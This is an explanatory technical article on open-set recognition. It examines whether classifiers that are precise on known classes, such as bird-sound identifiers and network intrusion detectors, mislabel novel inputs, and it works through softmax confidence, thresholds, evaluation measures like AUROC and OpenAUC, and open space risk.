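# Why a classifier that is very precise on known classes can mislabel new kinds of input as known

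## The claim, and how a classifier meets something it has never seen

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, a label from a fixed list. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then usually test it on fresh examples of the same classes. In use, the classifier also receives kinds of input that the list doesn't cover. It often gives these a listed label anyway, sometimes with high confidence. One common explanation is that a very precise model, meaning one that separates its own classes very well or divides them very finely, has overfitted to them and so responds too weakly to anything new. How far that is true depends on which of at least four meanings "precision" has in this setting.

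*A digital twin for real-time biodiversity forecasting with citizen science data* describes a classifier that identifies birds in Finland from recordings that members of the public make with a phone app. Its list has 263 of the 496 species ever recorded in the country. The developers included every breeding species, the non-breeding migrants and the most common vagrants (birds that stray in from elsewhere), and they consider it unlikely that a user will record anything else. That is probably right for most users, but someone who comes across one of the 233 missing species may well record it because it is so rare in Finland. Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues (2025), in *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, report a similar gap for BirdNET, a widely used sound classifier that covers more than 6,500 bird species worldwide. Its list includes 407 of the 527 species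 that the German Ornithologists' Society tracks, so it has no correct species label for the other 120.

### From input to label

The Finnish classifier cuts each recording into three-second segments and turns each segment into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies sound at each moment. Like an image classifier, it then passes the picture through a neural network with many layers of arithmetic. The layers before the last one reduce the picture to a list of numbers, called the features.

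The last layer turns the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each known class. As Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) describe in *COSTARR*, the layer multiplies each feature by the class's weight for that feature and adds up the products. Most networks also add a constant for each class. A toy photo classifier might have three labels, blackbird, song thrush and robin, and only three features, where a real network has hundreds or thousands. If a photograph of a blackbird yields the features 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and the weights for "blackbird" are 2.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the blackbird logit is (2.4 × 2.0) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 5.0. In this example, the same calculation with other weights gives 3.0 for song thrush and 1.0 for robin.

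Most classifiers then rescale the logits with a function called softmax. If z_j is the logit of class j, its softmax probability is

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the known classes. In the toy case exp(5) is about 148.4, exp(3) about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, which makes 171.2 in all. The probabilities come to 86.7% for blackbird, 11.7% for song thrush and 1.6% for robin. The classifier picks the largest, so the output is "blackbird", and the 86.7% is the softmax confidence.

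Now suppose the photograph shows a ring ouzel, a thrush that looks much like a blackbird with a white band across its breast. The calculation is the same, so if the features are close to those of a blackbird, the logits are too, and the output is again "blackbird" at about 87%. No step checks whether the right label is on the list, and softmax divides all the probability among the three listed birds. Some systems instead give each class its own probability. The Finnish classifier, for instance, reports a separately calibrated detection probability for each species. Its scores can therefore all be low at once, but an unlisted bird that sounds like a listed one can still get a high score.

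Developers can add a threshold, so that the system accepts the top label only if its score is high enough and otherwise treats the input as unknown or drops it. BirdNET's default minimum confidence is 0.1, and users can raise it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest softmax probability as a general-purpose score for this. Such a rule is a post-hoc detector, meaning it works on a finished network without retraining. In the toy case, a threshold of 90% rejects the ring ouzel, but it also rejects every real blackbird that scores 87%. The threshold is therefore useful only to the extent that novel inputs tend to score lower than known ones.

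### What counts as unknown

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes closed-set tests from open-set tests. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and its label y comes from a set C of known classes. A closed-set test also draws its labels from C, and closed-set accuracy is the share of its inputs that the model labels correctly. An open-set test adds inputs from a set U of unknown classes, none of which appear among the training labels. For each input in an open-set test, the model has to return probabilities over the classes in C and a score for whether the input belongs to any of them. One of the paper's tests uses photographs of 200 bird species. The classifier trains on 100 of them, and the other 100 appear only in the test.

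A novel input is one from a class the classifier does not know, and a false acceptance occurs when the classifier gives that input a known label. Confusing two known classes is a different error, and field data do not always show which has occurred. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities*, a study from Nebraska, reports that several of BirdNET's "Blue Grosbeak" detections were American Robins. BirdNET has labels for both birds, so it confused two known classes. Many of its "Grasshopper Sparrow" detections were insects in the background. BirdNET's list includes some non-bird sounds, so these were false acceptances only if it had no label for the insects.

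Whether an input is new also depends on what the labels stand for. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on images of Labrador dogs and British Shorthair cats, then shown a poodle and a sphynx cat. Both animals are new if the labels stand for breeds, but neither is if they stand for "dog" and "cat". The training images alone are not enough to determine which was meant.

### Three detection tasks

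Researchers work on this problem under several names. In open-set recognition, a system must label inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones. In novelty detection, it only has to reject the unknown ones. Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* that a novelty detector alone cannot tell one known class from another. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in its broad sense, means flagging any input that does not come from the same distribution as the training data, whether it belongs to a new class or differs only in style.

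Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, use camera traps to show why the difference matters. A network that has trained only on daylight photographs may receive infrared pictures taken at night. These look very different from the training images, but the animals in them can still belong to listed species. The correct response then depends on the task:

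| Task | Listed species, daylight | Listed species, night-time infrared | Unlisted species, daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Name the species | Name the species | Reject |
| Novelty detection | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| OOD detection, broad sense | Pass | Flag | Flag |

Papers define OOD detection, open-set recognition and novelty detection differently. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that for classifiers, OOD detection and open-set recognition are in practice the same problem, because most work on OOD detection is about detecting new classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition with a single known class. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution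 Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, assign new classes (semantic shift) to open-set recognition and changes in how the images look (covariate shift) to OOD detection.

The names also go with different tests. Open-set tests usually split one dataset's classes into known and novel, as with the 200 birds. OOD tests usually take one dataset as known and a different one as novel, for example small photographs of animals and vehicles against pictures of house numbers. A detector can do well on an OOD test by responding to differences in framing or image quality, even if it isn't sensitive to new classes themselves. Tests that split one dataset therefore match the claim about precision more closely.

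### How researchers score detection

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of known inputs the system accepts against the share of novel inputs it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area under it as the chance that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen novel one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

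Suppose three recordings of listed (known) species score 0.95, 0.87 and 0.60, and two of unlisted (novel) species score 0.70 and 0.40. Of the six pairs of one known and one novel recording, the known recording scores higher in all but one, the pair 0.60 and 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. No threshold separates these recordings perfectly. At 0.50 the system accepts all three known recordings but also a novel one, and at 0.75 it rejects both novel recordings but also a known one.

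AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every known input scored 99.9% and every novel input 99.0%, the AUROC would be 100%, because a threshold of 99.5% would catch every novel input. The classifier would still be badly overconfident, since it gave each novel input a known label with near-certainty. AUROC also doesn't measure whether known inputs were labeled correctly, and it doesn't indicate where to set the threshold.

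### The claim

Yoshihashi and colleagues gave an early version of the argument. Open-set classifiers of the time relied on networks trained only to tell known classes apart, and this, they wrote, "causes specialization of learned representations to known classes". Training rewards only features that help separate the listed classes. If none of the listed birds has a white breast band, detecting one doesn't improve the training score, so the network may never learn to do it. The last layer then receives the same features for the ring ouzel as for a blackbird. Rabinowitz and colleagues place the loss in the last layer itself. They argue that the features may still carry the information, but that small weights in that layer nearly cancel its effect on the logit.

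The stronger form of the claim is that the better a classifier is on its known classes, or the finer its labels, the worse it should be at noticing novelty. Vaze and colleagues wrote that "one may expect" stronger classifiers to have overfitted their features to the known classes and so to do poorly on unknown ones, but they disputed this because accuracy and novelty detection mostly rose together in their experiments. The stronger claim also does not follow from the argument about specialisation, since all networks trained only on known classes might share the weakness, and the more accurate ones might have less of it. In a 2019 conference poster, Yoshihashi and colleagues warned that closed-set classifiers may misrecognise unknowns even when they perform well on known classes, which is a good deal weaker than saying that they do so because they perform well.

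"Overfit" in this claim has to mean that the features fit the list of classes too closely, which a closed-set test cannot reveal. Usually, a model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples, which makes it inaccurate on new examples of the same classes. A classifier with high closed-set accuracy on a proper test does not have that problem.

### Four meanings of precision

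A classifier's precision for a label is the share of inputs given that label that actually belong to it. If BirdNET labels 100 clips "blackbird" and 90 of them contain a blackbird, its precision for that label is 90%. This figure depends on the recordings as well as on the network. If a test includes only species on the classifier's list, the classifier has no chance to label a new species as a known one (a false acceptance), so its precision on that test can be high regardless of how it treats new kinds of input.

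People also call a classifier precise when its closed-set accuracy is high. The remark by Vaze and colleagues relies on this meaning. Under it, we can test the claim directly by training several classifiers on the same classes to different levels of accuracy and comparing their AUROC on the same novel inputs. If the claim is right, AUROC should fall as accuracy rises.

A third meaning is confidence, which describes a single output, like the 87% for the ring ouzel, and can change while accuracy stays fixed. Doubling all the logits in the toy example, to 10, 6 and 2, keeps "blackbird" as the top class but raises its probability from 87% to 98%.

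The last meaning is granularity, or how specific the labels are. "Ring ouzel" is a finer label than "bird". People set the granularity when they choose the labels, before any training, and accuracy can rise as granularity falls. If a program replaces each species label with its family, accuracy can only stay the same or rise, because every correct species gives a correct family and some wrong species do too.

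The claim can therefore hold for one of these meanings and fail for another. If an experiment found that more accurate networks reject more novel birds, that would be evidence against the claim about accuracy. It would not show whether a network that has learned 200 species is worse at detecting that a bat is outside its known classes than one that has learned only "bird".

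## Precision and recall once unseen classes arrive

A closed-set test contains no novel inputs, so a classifier can reach high precision on it regardless of how it would handle them. In deployment, every novel input that the classifier assigns to a known class lowers its precision.

### The precision of labels in use

To work out precision in use, suppose that a share π of the incoming inputs is novel and the remaining 1 − π belongs to known classes. The classifier accepts a share a of the known inputs, meaning that they pass the threshold and get a label, and a share c of those labels is correct. It also accepts a share f of the novel inputs. This f is the false acceptance rate, and every label it produces is wrong. Out of all inputs, then, (1 − π)a are known inputs with a label, πf are novel inputs with a label, and (1 − π)ac have the correct label. Taking all the labels together, rather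 than one label such as "blackbird",

precision = (1 − π)ac / ((1 − π)a + πf).

In a closed-set test π is zero, so f drops out and the precision is simply c. Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − π)a gives a form that is easier to read:

precision = c / (1 + (π / (1 − π)) × (f / a)).

Precision in use depends on the ratio of novel to known inputs and on how often the classifier accepts novel inputs compared with known ones, neither of which a closed-set test measures.

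Suppose a classifier with a closed-set accuracy of 98% is given 10,000 recordings, 8,000 of listed species and 2,000 of unlisted ones. It labels 7,840 of the listed-species recordings correctly. Without a threshold, it mislabels the other 160 and gives all 2,000 recordings of unlisted species a listed name. Its precision is 7,840 out of 10,000, or 78.4%. Its recall on unlisted species, the share of their recordings that it flags as unknown, is zero.

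Suppose the classifier now has a threshold that rejects 60% of the novel recordings and 400 known ones, 300 of which had the correct label. It still labels 7,600 known recordings, 7,540 of them correctly, and 800 novel ones, so its precision is 7,540 out of 8,400, or 89.8%. It flags 1,600 recordings as unknown, and 1,200 of them, or 75%, are novel. A stricter threshold rejects 85% of the novel recordings and 1,600 known ones, 1,450 of which had the correct label. Precision rises to 6,390 out of 6,700, or 95.4%, but only 1,700 of the 3,300 flagged recordings are novel. The table also includes a lenient threshold that rejects 20 known recordings, 15 of which had the correct label.

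| Threshold | Known recordings rejected (of 8,000) | Novel recordings rejected (of 2,000) | Precision of species labels | "Unknown" flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78.4% | no flags |
| Lenient | 20 | 380 | 81.5% | 95% |
| Middle | 400 | 1,200 | 89.8% | 75% |
| Strict | 1,600 | 1,700 | 95.4% | 51.5% |

As the threshold gets stricter, the species labels become more precise and the classifier catches more novel birds, contrary to the claim that precision makes a classifier less sensitive to novelty. The ratio f/a falls from 1 without a threshold to 0.42 at the middle threshold and 0.19 at the strict one, because novel recordings in this example tend to score lower than known ones. If they scored just as high, f would equal a at every threshold, and precision could never exceed 80%. The gain also depends on how many novel inputs score high enough to pass even a strict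 threshold. However, the strict threshold discards 1,450 correct identifications, more than 18% of the total.

The last column supports the claim in a narrower sense. If users insist that an "unknown" flag should almost never be a false alarm, the developer has to choose the lenient threshold, and 81% of the novel birds then get a listed name. But every row describes the same trained network, so the system's insensitivity here comes from the choice of threshold, not overfitting.

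### When new kinds are rare

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 recordings are novel, and the classifier again rejects 5% of the known recordings and 60% of the novel ones. It flags 490 known recordings and 120 novel ones, so only about 20% of its 610 flags are right, although the network and the threshold haven't changed. For 90% of its flags to be right while still flagging the same 120 novel recordings, the classifier could reject at most 13 of the 9,800 known ones.

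The rarity of new species also makes high precision in the field weak evidence that a classifier can detect them. Without any threshold, the same classifier would label 9,604 of these 10,000 recordings correctly, a precision of 96%. That is only two points below its closed-set accuracy, even though it would give every bird of a new species a listed name.

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging an alarm. Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to software that detects computer intrusions. Intrusions make up a tiny part of all activity, so a detector can catch most of them and still raise mainly false alarms. Under assumptions Axelsson considered reasonable, an alarm is very useful only if the false alarm rate is around 1 in 100,000, which may be unattainable.

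### Measures that combine labelling and rejection

Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single F-score, their harmonic mean. The usual open-set version covers only the known classes, so a novel input affects it only when it is given a known label, which lowers that label's precision. *OpenAUC* (2022) shows that two systems can therefore get the same score even if one is worse at detecting novel inputs. Suppose one system correctly flags an unlisted bird as unknown but calls a blackbird a robin, while another calls the unlisted bird a robin and flags the blackbird as unknown. Each produces one false "robin" and misses one blackbird, so their F-scores are equal, although only the first flags the unlisted bird. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a system can match another's F-score without catching any novel inputs.

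Wilderness Impact measures how much precision an object detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in an image, loses to unknown objects. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues introduced it in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020). It is the precision on known objects alone, divided by the precision when the test also includes unknown objects, minus one. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) takes both precisions at a recall of 80%. For the classifier above, the measure equals (π / (1 − π)) × (f / a), which is 0.25 without a threshold and about 0.11 at the middle threshold. It therefore doubles if a test has twice as many unknown objects for each known one, even if the detector is no worse. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) criticizes the measure for describing a single operating point, which leaves out the trade-off between precision and recall.

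The **false positive rate at 95% recall** (FPR95) also uses a single threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of known inputs, then reports the share of novel inputs that it accepts. In the worked example, the middle threshold accepts 95% of known recordings, so the FPR95 is 40%. Figures for real classifiers can be worse. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested a large image classifier with 1,000 known classes on four collections of novel images. With a threshold on softmax confidence, the FPR95 ranged from 52% to 75%. Their post-hoc detector, which lowers an input's score when its features are unusual for the predicted class, reduced the range to 26%–62%.

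FPR95 does not depend on how common novel inputs are, so it can be a poor guide to precision in use. Two of the four collections had an FPR95 of 65% with softmax confidence. At that rate, if one input in five were novel, precision could not exceed 85% even if the classifier labelled every known input correctly. If nine in ten were novel, precision could not exceed 14%.

FPR95 also doesn't measure whether known inputs get the right label. Calling every accepted blackbird a robin would not worsen a classifier's FPR95. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore propose a variant that sets the threshold where the classifier keeps 95% of its correct labels. With this threshold, softmax confidence accepted between 39% and 64% of novel images on the same four collections. These figures are lower than the FPR95 figures because known inputs with wrong labels tend to score low, so the threshold can be stricter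 and still keep 95% of the correct labels.

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) proposed the open-set classification rate curve, which plots the correct classification rate (vertical axis) against the false acceptance rate f (horizontal axis) at every threshold. The correct classification rate is the share of all known inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, or a × c. In the worked example, it falls from 98% at 100% false acceptance to 94% at 40% and 80% at 15%. With no threshold, it equals the closed-set accuracy. The correct classification rate is measured only on known inputs and the false acceptance rate only on novel ones, so the curve does not change with the mix of the two. To calculate precision in a particular setting, a user also needs π.

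The share of known inputs that a classifier accepts and labels correctly can fall steeply when its threshold is set to let in very few novel ones. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it with characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. With a softmax threshold that let in 10% of these characters, the network accepted and correctly labelled 90% of the digits. That share fell to 8% when the threshold let in 1% of the characters, and to zero at 0.1%. When the novel inputs were photographs of animals and vehicles, the share was 93% at 1% false acceptance, so the result depends heavily on how closely the novel inputs resemble the known ones.

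AUROC averages over all of this. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trained a network to recognise dog breeds and tested it with images of things such as vehicles and food. They compared a threshold on the largest logit with OpenMax, a detector that models how far an input's features lie from the average for each class. Which of them looks better depends on the measure:

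| Measure | Largest logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| Correct classification at 10% false acceptance | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| Correct classification at 1% false acceptance | 50.3% | 55.4% |
| Correct classification at 0.1% false acceptance | 14.2% | 27.9% |

A user who can tolerate very few false acceptances would do better with OpenMax, despite its lower AUROC. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using AUROC to judge open-set systems.

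Some papers reduce the open-set classification rate curve to the area under it, which again averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Bisgin and colleagues add that curves for different methods can end at different points. If many novel inputs score so close to 1 that the computer cannot distinguish their scores, no threshold gives a low false acceptance rate.

Even the full curve is an average over classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that, as the softmax threshold rises, the classes hardest to recognise lose correct labels much faster than the easy ones. In a bird survey, for example, a threshold could remove nearly all records of one difficult species while the overall rate of correct labels fell only a little.

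**OpenAUC.** *OpenAUC* proposes a measure based on pairs, like AUROC. It is the chance that the classifier labels a random known input correctly and also scores it higher than a random novel one. In the earlier AUROC example, known recordings scored 0.95, 0.87 and 0.60 and novel ones scored 0.70 and 0.40, so the known recording was ahead in five of the six pairs. If the classifier gives the 0.87 recording the wrong species, both of that recording's winning pairs stop counting, and OpenAUC is 3/6, or 50%. If the error is on the 0.60 recording instead, only one winning pair is lost, and OpenAUC is 4/6, or 67%. The smaller penalty seems right, since a threshold is more likely to remove an error that scores 0.60 than one that scores 0.87. Multiplying accuracy by AUROC gives 56% in both cases.

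OpenAUC still averages over every false acceptance rate. The paper acknowledges that this could mislead for uses such as self-driving cars, where only results at low rates matter, and suggests measuring part of the curve instead.

Joint measures are useful for choosing a system, but they are a poor test of whether accuracy harms novelty detection, because accuracy is part of the score. Suppose two classifiers both have an AUROC of 80%, but one has a closed-set accuracy of 60% and the other 90%. OpenAUC cannot exceed accuracy, so the less accurate classifier scores at most 60%. The other scores at least 70%, because at most 10% of pairs can be excluded for a wrong label. The more accurate classifier therefore scores at least ten points higher, although it is no better at separating known from novel inputs. AUROC, despite its faults, is a better measure for testing whether accuracy harms novelty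 detection.

A developer whose classifier scores well on any of these averages must still choose a threshold. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, tested video classifiers on clips of which half showed a known action and half an unknown one. On one dataset, a classifier had a closed-set accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 87%, but with the threshold fixed at 0.5, it correctly accepted or rejected only 51% of clips, about as many as guessing would. The AUROC means that a better threshold existed.

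### Precision on known traffic and unseen attacks

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, used about 1.8 million records of ordinary and hostile network traffic. To simulate "zero-day" attacks, which a system has not seen before, they left two types of attack, Heartbleed and SQL injection, out of the training data and included them in the test. The table shows each method's precision on known traffic beside its AUROC for telling the unseen attacks from known traffic.

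| Method | Precision on known traffic | AUROC for unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MultiStage | 97.2% | 80.1% |
| Siamese network | 91.1% | 72.1% |
| OpenMax | 83.6% | 72.0% |
| DOC | 83.3% | 57.0% |
| CROSR | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| CLOSR | 81.8% | 97.4% |

If precision made a method less sensitive to novelty, the last column would rise from top to bottom. CLOSR, the method Wilkie and colleagues developed, fits this pattern, with the lowest precision and by far the best detection. MultiStage doesn't fit, because it has the highest precision and the second-best detection. The rank correlation between precision and detection is −0.2, where −1 would match the claim perfectly. Without CLOSR, it is +0.4. With so few methods, neither figure is good evidence of a relationship in either direction.

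The methods differ much less in closed-set accuracy, which is above 99% for all six. Their precision figures are lower and vary more, presumably because they are averaged over classes, with a rare attack given the same weight as ordinary traffic. If a method mislabels a few hundred ordinary records as a rare attack, its accuracy hardly changes, but its precision for that attack can fall sharply. CLOSR's low precision therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it mislabels much traffic overall.

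The study also suggests that the two goals may not have to conflict. MultiStage uses one model to name known traffic and another to look for anomalies, so making the first more precise need not weaken the second. Wilkie and colleagues also report results for a combination in which the Siamese network supplies the labels and CLOSR decides what to reject. This combination has the Siamese network's accuracy of 99.8%, the highest of the six, and CLOSR's AUROC of 97.4%. Before any rejection, its precision on known traffic would also be the Siamese network's 91.1% instead of CLOSR's 81.8%. The paper gives the combination an "OpenAUC" of 97.2%, but it calculates this by multiplying accuracy by AUROC instead of using the pairwise measure described above. With accuracy this high, the two can differ by only a fraction of a point.

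Two unseen attacks are a very small sample, and results can differ greatly between them. In a simpler task, where systems only had to separate hostile traffic from ordinary traffic, a conventional neural network averaged an AUROC of 99.96% on known attacks. On the unseen attacks, it reached 99.6% for SQL injection, perhaps because its training data included other attacks on websites, but only 7.2% for Heartbleed. Guessing would give 50%, so the network usually rated Heartbleed as less hostile than ordinary traffic. Wilkie and colleagues interpret the poor results of such classifiers on unseen attacks as a sign of overfitting to known traffic, which is also the explanation behind the claim. But their own detector was trained on the known attacks too, and it did slightly better on those (99.99%) while averaging 99.7% on the two unseen ones.

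Even that detector would raise many false alarms in practice. At the threshold needed to catch 95% of an unseen attack type, it flagged 0.53% of ordinary traffic on average, about 530 times the rate Axelsson considered necessary.

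## Confidence is not evidence of membership

Softmax confidence, the score usually compared with a threshold, measures how much higher the top class scores than the other known classes. The top class can score much higher than the rest even when the input is a poor match for every known class.

### What softmax compares

Suppose one photograph gives the three-bird classifier logits of 8 for blackbird, 2 for song thrush and 1 for robin, and another gives 2, −4 and −5. The other photograph scores six points lower on every class, so it matches all three birds far less well. Its softmax confidence for "blackbird" is still the same 99.7%. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max), where z_max is the largest logit, shows why:

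confidence = 1 / Σ_k exp(z_k − z_max).

For both photographs the differences are 0, −6 and −7, so the sum is 1.0034. The level of the logits has dropped out.

Confidence can also rise when the input matches the top class no better than before. In the earlier example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 gave "blackbird" a confidence of 86.7%. If the blackbird logit stays at 5 while the other two fall to 0 and −1, the confidence rises to 99.1%. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) suggests that this helps explain "fooling" images, artificial patterns that get a confident label although people see nothing in them. Many of these images produced very low scores for the competing classes.

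The 99.7% is a conditional probability: the chance that the bird is a blackbird, given that it is one of the three on the list. The full chance is

P(blackbird | photo) = P(blackbird | photo, listed species) × P(listed species | photo).

If there is a 50% chance that the bird is on the list, the chance that it is a blackbird is just under 50%. A standard classifier does not estimate the chance that the bird is on the list and in effect sets it to 100%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this the closed-set assumption, which is that no classes exist beyond the fixed set in the data.

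A softmax threshold rejects inputs the classifier is uncertain about, which are not the same as unknown inputs. Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) makes a similar distinction between uncertain and unknown inputs. Some classifiers have long declined to answer when their confidence is low, but their purpose is to avoid confusing one known class with another.

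### What the largest logit keeps

A simple alternative is to put the threshold on the largest logit itself, which is 8 for one photograph and 2 for the other. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a close relative, the logarithm of Σ_k exp(z_k), which they call the negative energy. It comes to 8.003 and 2.003 here. The two scores are connected to softmax by

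log(confidence) = z_max − log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between known and novel inputs. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its softmax confidence was 1.0 for a picture from one of those classes and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

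Softmax loses information about the length of the feature vector, often called its magnitude. Apart from any added constant, each logit is the product of this length, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Longer features therefore spread the logits apart and raise softmax confidence, but confidence levels off near 100% while the largest logit keeps growing. Novel images tend to have shorter features. When Vaze and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with the largest logit on their improved networks, AUROC rose on all six standard tests, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, likewise found that scores sensitive to magnitude did better on networks trained only on known classes. The advantage could disappear when training had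 deliberately shrunk the features of example unknowns, because this also shrank the features of known classes that resembled them.

Across six collections of novel images, Liu and colleagues' energy score cut the average share of novel images accepted from 51% to 33%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number collections.

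Ordinary training does not guarantee that known inputs will have higher logits. The usual training loss is −log(p) for the correct class, which depends only on differences between logits. A blackbird with logits of 8, 2 and 1 has the same loss as one with logits of 2, −4 and −5. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives an example in which a classifier has the right probabilities for the known classes, but its energy score does not reflect how common an input is in the training data. The level of the logits is useful because trained networks usually give known inputs higher logits, but a developer has to check that this is true of each network.

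A classifier can give each class its own probability by applying the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z. Each probability then depends on the size of its own logit. A logit of 8 gives 99.97% and a logit of 2 gives 88%, which is lower but still high. A network trained this way would also produce different logits. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) reports that such networks give unknown inputs lower confidence than softmax networks do, because each output is trained on examples outside its class as well as inside it.

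### Open space risk

Closed-set training places boundaries between the known classes but does not limit how far each class extends. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs by a flat boundary. The classifier labels everything on one side "dog", including a raccoon, however far it lies from any dog in the training set.

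They call the region far from all training examples open space, and define the open space risk of a recognition function f as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 if the system recognises x as the class of interest and 0 otherwise, and O is the open space. S is a large ball that contains both the training examples of that class and the open space labelled as that class. The ratio is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from the training data. Geng and colleagues extend it to several classes by setting f(x) to 1 whenever the system accepts x as any of them.

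Suppose there are only two features, the training blackbirds fill a circle of radius 1, and S is a circle of radius 10. A straight boundary through the centre of S labels half of it "blackbird", an area of 50π. If the blackbirds' circle, with an area of π, lies entirely in that half, the open space risk is 49/50, or 98%. A rule that accepts only inputs within 1.5 of the centre of the blackbirds' circle has a risk of 1.25/2.25, or 56%. A softmax threshold reduces the risk much less, because with two classes and a straight boundary, requiring 99% confidence instead of 50% moves the boundary towards the blackbirds but still leaves an accepted region that extends without limit.

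Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising this risk together with the error on the training data. Their method adds a second boundary parallel to the original one, and the system accepts only inputs that fall between the two.

The formula is more useful as a definition than as a measurement. In the example, the straight boundary's risk rises from 98% to 99.98% if S has a radius of 100, even though the classifier is the same. The formula also measures volume, not how often novel inputs occur there. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one possible definition, and Bendale and Boult add that it doesn't specify how to measure distance. They argue for measuring distance between features, because distances between pixels are only weakly related to what a picture shows.

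### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for a common type of network, confidence in open space can come arbitrarily close to 100%. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region l, its logits are f(x) = V_l x + a_l, where V_l is a matrix with one row per class and a_l is a list of constants.

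Their theorem takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. If no V_l has two identical rows, then for almost every x and any ε > 0 there is an α and a class k for which

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε,

and the confidence tends to 1 as α grows. The proof has two steps. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on every logit changes along a straight line as α increases, so the class with the steepest upward slope pulls ahead of the rest. Suppose that the blackbird logit is 0.5α and the song thrush logit is 0.3α + 2, with robin far behind. At α = 20 they are 10 and 8, and the confidence is 88%. At α = 50 they are 25 and 17, and it is 99.97%.

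The largest logit doesn't help in this example, because it rises from 10 to 25 and makes the more distant input look more familiar. Dividing all the logits by a constant only delays the rise in confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles of networks and several other measures of uncertainty. Under somewhat different conditions, it shows that pushing even one input variable to an extreme makes the network's uncertainty settle at a fixed level, where it no longer changes as the input gets stranger. This matters for data such as hospital measurements.

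The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values have a fixed range. To test whether this limit matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident about them, which typically took a factor of between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training set. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images. On real images, one of their networks, trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on known classes and 80% on house numbers, and the two sets of scores overlapped a lot.

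Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so the theorem does not apply. Batch normalisation, which uses averages from the training data, may not keep them bounded. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a lead of six points is enough for 99.7% confidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose logits depend on distance to the training examples gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples, so not all classifiers have this problem.

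The theorem's conditions do not require accuracy, fine labels or even training, so a network with random weights can satisfy them as well as an excellent classifier can. High confidence far from the data is therefore not, by itself, a sign that a network has overfitted to its known classes.

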